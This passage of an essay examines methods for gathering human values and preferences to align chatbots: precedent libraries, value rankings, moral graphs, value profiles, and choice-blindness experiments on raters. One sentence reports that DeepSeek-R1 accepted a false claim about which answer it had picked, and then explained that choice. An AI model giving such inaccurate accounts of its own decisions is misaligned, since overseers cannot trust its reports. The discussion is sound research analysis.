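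A developer with two candidate rules can partly remedy this problem by asking people about the requests on which the rules conflict, such as the cannabis grower's. Clifford and colleagues similarly suggest sending unstable examples to people for closer inspection before training on them. The developer can also show raters both rules and ask which one they meant, although some raters may have had neither in mind.

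### Selection, relevance and old mistakes

Whoever picks the cases influences the result. OpenAI's researchers chose the prompts in their study and acknowledge that this shaped the feedback. If they had included no request like the cannabis grower's, nobody would have noticed that the judgments fit two rules. In their 2023 version, Chen and Zhang suggest that the cases in a good library should cover the subject well, leave few details to guess, and provoke some disagreement. The people who will live with the rules could also add cases, as Kuo and colleagues' students did. This spreads the influence more widely, but people who contribute more cases will still have more influence.

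It is also hard to say which precedent is relevant. Software that compares texts may retrieve a case because it mentions the same place or person, and miss one that raises the same moral issue in different words. Chen and Zhang address this by having a person screen the results and, if necessary, search again for cases that are similar in a particular respect. But their crowdworkers agreed no better than chance on which precedents to choose, so screening doesn't guarantee that people will agree on what is relevant.

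Even a relevant precedent meant to support a claim can make a model less likely to approve it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave seven models borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, together with written rules and three near-copies of each request. In one request, an Airbnb guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. With no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a refund in three of six attempts. When the past cases were much worse, such as a stay with no running water, and the researchers hid the decisions in those cases, it never approved the refund. The hot-water problem apparently looked minor by comparison. All six Claude and GPT models in the study also approved fewer requests after seeing strong past cases than after seeing weak ones.

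The most serious objection is that an early mistake can become a precedent and spread to every similar case. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing only the recorded decisions in past cases. When the same three cases were marked "approve" instead of "deny", DeepSeek's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. Warning it that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written rules reduced the effect to 22 points. Three other models also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest Claude and GPT models showed no clear tendency to do so. The requests weren't moral questions, and models might behave differently on those.

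However, a model that ignores recorded decisions when they are wrong may also ignore them when they are right, and then the library does little to make its answers consistent. To avoid this, the model would have to distinguish good precedents from bad ones, but contested questions have no agreed answers to check them against.

Courts correct mistaken precedents by overruling them. Caputo notes that precedent can bind judges who disagree with it, but not absolutely. An AI system can make corrections easy. In *Case as Judge* (2026), each sufficiently similar case in an editable library contributes one vote according to its current label, so correcting a label changes later decisions without retraining a model.

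Someone has to notice a mistaken precedent before it can be corrected, and the precedent alone doesn't show whether the original decision was close. Suppose 60% of the public would want a moral objection to the manager's plan, and a panel of three random people sets the precedent. The panel has a 35% chance of deciding against the majority view, and if it does, binding precedent will make later answers follow that decision. Storing the vote with the case would at least show when a decision was two to one, and a developer could put such cases to a larger panel before treating them as settled.

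## Should raters be asked which answer they prefer or which values guided them?

Asking raters about their values gives a developer information that a preference label lacks, but nobody has yet shown that this information is more reliable. A rater who ranks fairness above politeness may not have chosen an answer for that reason, and the ranking may not predict their next choice.

### How often do values decide a preference?

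Participants in PRISM could explain in their own words why they liked some answers more than others. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used these explanations to check what the preferences were about. They sampled 200 participants who had had at least three conversations about values or controversial subjects. GPT-5.4 then sorted the reasons people gave in 775 conversations, and an explanation could contain several reasons or none:

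| Stated reason | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Showing several viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the user's values | 11.4% |

If values often decided these preferences, people should have mentioned them more when the two answers differed more in values. The researchers had GPT-5.4 extract the values in each chosen and rejected answer, then divided the pairs into quarters by how far apart those values were. Mentions of value agreement rose from 5.7% in the most similar quarter to 15.5% in the second, but fell to 13.9% in the third and 10.4% in the least similar.

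A developer therefore can't assume that raters share the values in the answers they prefer, even when the conversation is about values. Suppose values decide one choice in ten, and the other nine depend on unrelated qualities that favor each answer equally often. If every rater wanted chatbots to object to discrimination, they would still pick the objecting answer only 55% of the time (all of the one tenth and half of the rest). A reward model trained on these labels would learn only a weak preference for objecting, even though the raters all wanted it. If the objecting answers were also better written, the labels could show a strong preference for them, mostly because of the writing.

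The 11.4% probably understates the influence of values, though. Someone may call an answer about abortion "informative" partly because it agrees with them, and GPT-5.4 had instructions to count only reasons that the explanation supported. The answers may also have expressed values too similar to affect the choice, as in the Community Alignment project. Yao and colleagues treat the percentages as stated reasons, not causes. Measuring the causes would require pairs of answers that differ in their values but match in length, accuracy and style.

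### Ranking values in a concrete situation

To collect values directly, the same researchers built a dataset called Re3Culture with people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They report over 700 participants, although they give the number as 924 in an appendix. Participants first filled in two standard questionnaires about their general values. One measures ten broad values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, conformity and self-direction.

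Participants then picked questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they selected the relevant values from a list, ranked them, and wrote an answer guided by the ranking. They did this once for what their community expects and once for what they personally believe. The dataset has 6,402 such records and more than 20,000 general principles participants wrote about topics such as family and work.

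One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. Speaking for the community, they ranked modesty first, rewarding competence second and social harmony third, and answered that people shouldn't stay in the background but should be humble about their successes. Speaking for themselves, they left out modesty, ranked rewarding competence first, and wrote that nobody should have to stay in the background. An ordinary preference label wouldn't show which of these standards the participant was applying.

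The questionnaires predicted these rankings poorly. GPT-5.4 assigned each selected value to one of Schwartz's ten, and the researchers checked whether each participant's top-ranked value also scored higher on their questionnaire than the others they had selected. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Questionnaires from people with very different general values predicted the rankings less well, so a participant's own questionnaire did contain a little information about their rankings.

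This resembles the gap between abstract and concrete judgments in the psychology experiments, but the test was hard. It compared only values that the participant had already selected as relevant, and a questionnaire might be much better at predicting which values someone selects. The researchers also kept only questions where different priorities could lead to different answers, which makes close calls more likely.

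Measurement error must explain some of the result too. The questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values, and GPT-5.4 had to fit phrases such as "protecting people's dignity and saving face" into a single category. Suppose each person had one fixed order of values, which the questionnaire and the ranking both measured with independent errors. The two would agree 53% of the time if each were right about 62% of the time (0.62 × 0.62 plus 0.38 × 0.38). That is a lot of error, so people's priorities probably differ between situations. But no one ranked the values for the same question on two occasions, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from error and how much from changing priorities.

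The results by topic also suggest that priorities depend on the situation. On law, rights and social justice, conformity received more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, where the weights of all ten values add up to 1). On personal life choices, self-direction received much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A person can consistently care about rules in court and independence in choosing a career, but no single ranking of values could express both.

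However, participants worked from a different list of values for each question. The researchers compiled the lists from values that language models produced, some of them while role-playing members of various cultures. If the list for a career question contained more values about independence, people would have selected more of them. Participants could add their own values, but picking one from the list is easier.

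### Do people's answers fit the values they ranked?

The best argument for asking about values is that people can give the same answer for different reasons. In Re3Culture, two Singaporeans each wrote that neighbours shouldn't pressure anyone to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One prioritized educating people with facts, then using resources responsibly, while the other put people's freedom to choose how they live first. If the heatwave threatened power cuts, the first person might accept some pressure while the second still objected. The researchers selected such cases as illustrations, so we don't know how common they are.

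To show that the rankings are informative, Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each written answer fitted the participant's ranked values. They then swapped the top two values, left the answer unchanged, and had the model judge it again:

| Model's verdict | Participant's own ranking | Top two values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fits the values and shows their order | 34.9% | 12.5% |
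| Answer fits the values, order unclear | 60.4% | 72.0% |
| Answer conflicts with the values or their order | 4.7% | 15.5% |

Overall, 95.3% of answers fitted the original ranking and 84.5% fitted the altered one. The researchers conclude that an explicit ranking gives a model clearer direction than a preference does. The drop is evidence that the order of the values matters, but most answers still fitted the altered ranking, and about 60% didn't show which value came first. On contested questions, people often share the same values but rank them differently, so a developer most needs to know the order.

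The procedure also partly explains the 95.3% rate. Participants were told to write an answer consistent with the values they had just ranked, and reviewers sent back any answer in which a lower-ranked value dominated or the selected values played no part. The high rate therefore shows that participants followed their instructions. It would be much the same if they had first decided on an answer and then picked values to match.

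The judging model also seems to have been lenient. If an answer shows that the first value outweighed the second, it should conflict with the reversed order. The model found the original order in 34.9% of the answers but reported a conflict in only 15.5% after the swap, so at least 19% of the answers received inconsistent verdicts. A tougher test would pair each answer with the ranking that another participant gave for the same question. If those pairs also fitted about 90% of the time, we would learn little about the individual from the rankings.

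Re3Culture can't settle whether to ask raters for their preferences or their values, because its participants never chose between ready-made answers. Without those choices, nobody can check whether the participants' ranked values predict their preferences, or whether the rankings are more stable than the preferences.

Ranked values are also expensive to collect. The quality rules required at least half of a participant's records to take eight minutes or more. At the study's cost of roughly $15 to $28.50 per hour, eight minutes costs $2 to $3.80, compared with $0.50 per rating in the example from Ghafouri and colleagues. But each record includes both the community's view and the participant's own, with a written answer for each.

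### Asking what people pay attention to

A ranking is hard to use if people mean different things by the same word. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to avoid this problem by asking what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a proper conversation. Only the second counts as part of a value, because it reflects something they care about beyond the choice of restaurant.

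This method divides "honesty" into several values. One person tries to notice where their evidence is weak, another tries to notice how the listener might misread them, and a third tries to notice whether the words feel true to who they are. A chatbot that followed the first would add caveats, while one that followed the second would choose its phrasing more carefully.

The researchers tried the method with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Participants picked one of three prompts. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do; in another, a parent wants help with a 10-year-old who refuses to do homework. The process then had two stages:

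1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what an AI system should consider in its reply. If the participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves or about someone they admired. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about someone who moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants read three stories each and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

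The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows, each tied to a context such as advising someone in distress. The researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links, to find the wisest value for a context. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, both judgments count in C's favour.

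Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. Nearly all (97%) ended up with a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also found some evidence that values held by people with relevant experience moved up the ranking. Among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, its position improved under PageRank but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This evidence covers only one value on one prompt, and the value came up in about 13 of 60 conversations (22%).

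Agreement about which values are wiser is harder to interpret, because the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They also report that the graph had only one small loop of circular judgments. But if GPT-4 usually wrote stories in only one direction between two values, participants had few chances to create a loop. Showing half of them a story about the opposite change would show how much their judgments depend on the story GPT-4 writes.

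Another result could undermine the claim that values cards are specific. When participants saw cards written for their own prompt mixed with cards from the other two, they picked both kinds almost equally often (38.2% and 38.3%). The researchers think this shows that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are too broad to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework. The software had preselected cards close to the participant's own value, which would make a difference between the two kinds harder to detect.

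The 2024 study didn't train a model on the graph. The researchers suggest looking up the winning value for each context and having people or an AI grader score answers against it. The value's card would then be one more written criterion that graders still have to interpret.

### Inferring values from past ratings

Later work has also inferred raters' values instead of asking about them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model read some of a rater's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model then used only this "value profile" to predict how the same person would rate other items. For example, when predicting whether a rater would call refusing a vaccine moral, it gave a 92% chance of "moral" for a profile that stressed individual liberty and a 94% chance of "immoral" for one that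 put the collective good first.

The researchers compared these profiles with the examples they came from:

share of information kept = improvement in prediction from the profile / improvement from the examples

Improvement here is the drop in the average penalty for wrong predictions, compared with a model given no information about the rater. If the examples lowered the penalty from 1.00 to 0.90, a profile that kept 70% of the information would lower it to 0.93. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets in the study. They also predicted ratings better than demographics did, except on a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology were strong predictors.

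A figure of 70% doesn't mean that the profiles predicted 70% of ratings correctly. On all four datasets, the raw examples contained more information than the profiles. One of the four had no real raters, because the researchers treated each written value, right or duty in it as a person. They also tested PRISM, whose task is closest to ordinary RLHF, but it had too few ratings for a firm result. Its profiles differed on matters such as whether the rater liked simple or comprehensive answers, which fits the finding that PRISM preferences often depend more on an answer's quality than on its values.

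Profiles are easier to inspect than a list of ratings, and people could correct their own. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that several sets of values may explain the same ratings, and the model may choose among them arbitrarily. The same problem arose with the two rules that fitted all four judgments about when a chatbot should object. The researchers didn't ask raters whether they recognised themselves in the profiles, so a profile may predict someone's ratings well but attribute them to reasons that the person would reject.

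A written description of values may be unnecessary if prediction is the only goal. In the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) built a system that set a new record for predicting individuals' subjective judgments, using a more general way of training models to adapt to varied examples. The main reason to put values into words is to let people read them and object to them.

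### Can people report their own reasons?

The most serious objection to asking for reasons is that people may make them up afterwards. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Jonathan Haidt later argued that people make moral judgments in a similar way, reaching a quick intuitive verdict first and then reasoning mainly to justify it.

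In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers in an RLHF task and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

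The experiment shows that people can write a plausible explanation for a choice they didn't make, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. The result also casts doubt on the high approval in the moral graph study, since people who defend an answer they rejected might also accept a values card that doesn't describe them. Researchers could check this by occasionally giving participants someone else's card.

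But people who explain a choice they really made may well be right about the reason, so a 91% failure rate doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary explanations are false. Some of Wu's participants also noticed more than they reported. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swaps, and some who hadn't objected gave explanations that matched their original choice. Participants no longer saw the two answers side by side, and someone who considered them about equally good could sincerely find merit in either.

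People may know their own views better on questions they care about. In earlier experiments that secretly reversed answers on moral and political issues, participants noticed 33–50% of the changes at the time, compared with 9% in Wu's study, but still missed at least half. Wu also cites an experiment in which such reversals shifted people's voting intentions. Asking for a reason can therefore change a preference as well as record it, at least when people defend a position they didn't start with.

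Ranking values before writing an answer, as in Re3Culture, doesn't avoid the objection, because a participant may know what they want to say as soon as they read the question, then choose values that support it. Inferring values from ratings avoids relying on the rater's account, but a language model may then be inventing the reasons. AI judges' accounts of their own choices are no more dependable. When Wu falsely told the model DeepSeek-R1 that it had picked the other answer, it accepted this 1.5% of the time if its earlier explanation was still in the conversation, but 51.7% of the time if only its choice was.

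Invented reasons are useless to a developer who wants to know why a rater chose an answer, but they may still show what the rater is prepared to defend. That is closer to what a panel with authority over a chatbot's rules should provide. A reason that someone thought of after choosing can also predict their later choices.

The evidence that stated values predict choices is mixed. *CoVal*'s criteria predicted the crowd's ranking of the original answers only modestly better than chance, and stated reasons didn't fully match choices in the larger kidney study. Developers should therefore test stated values before training on them. Suppose a rater prefers the answer with the moral objection and says fairness to women matters more than a neutral tone. The developer could later show them a pair in which the objecting answer is shorter and less polished, and another in which the manager wants to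 avoid hiring older people. If the rater keeps choosing the objection, the stated value is a useful guide to their judgments, whether or not it caused their first choice.
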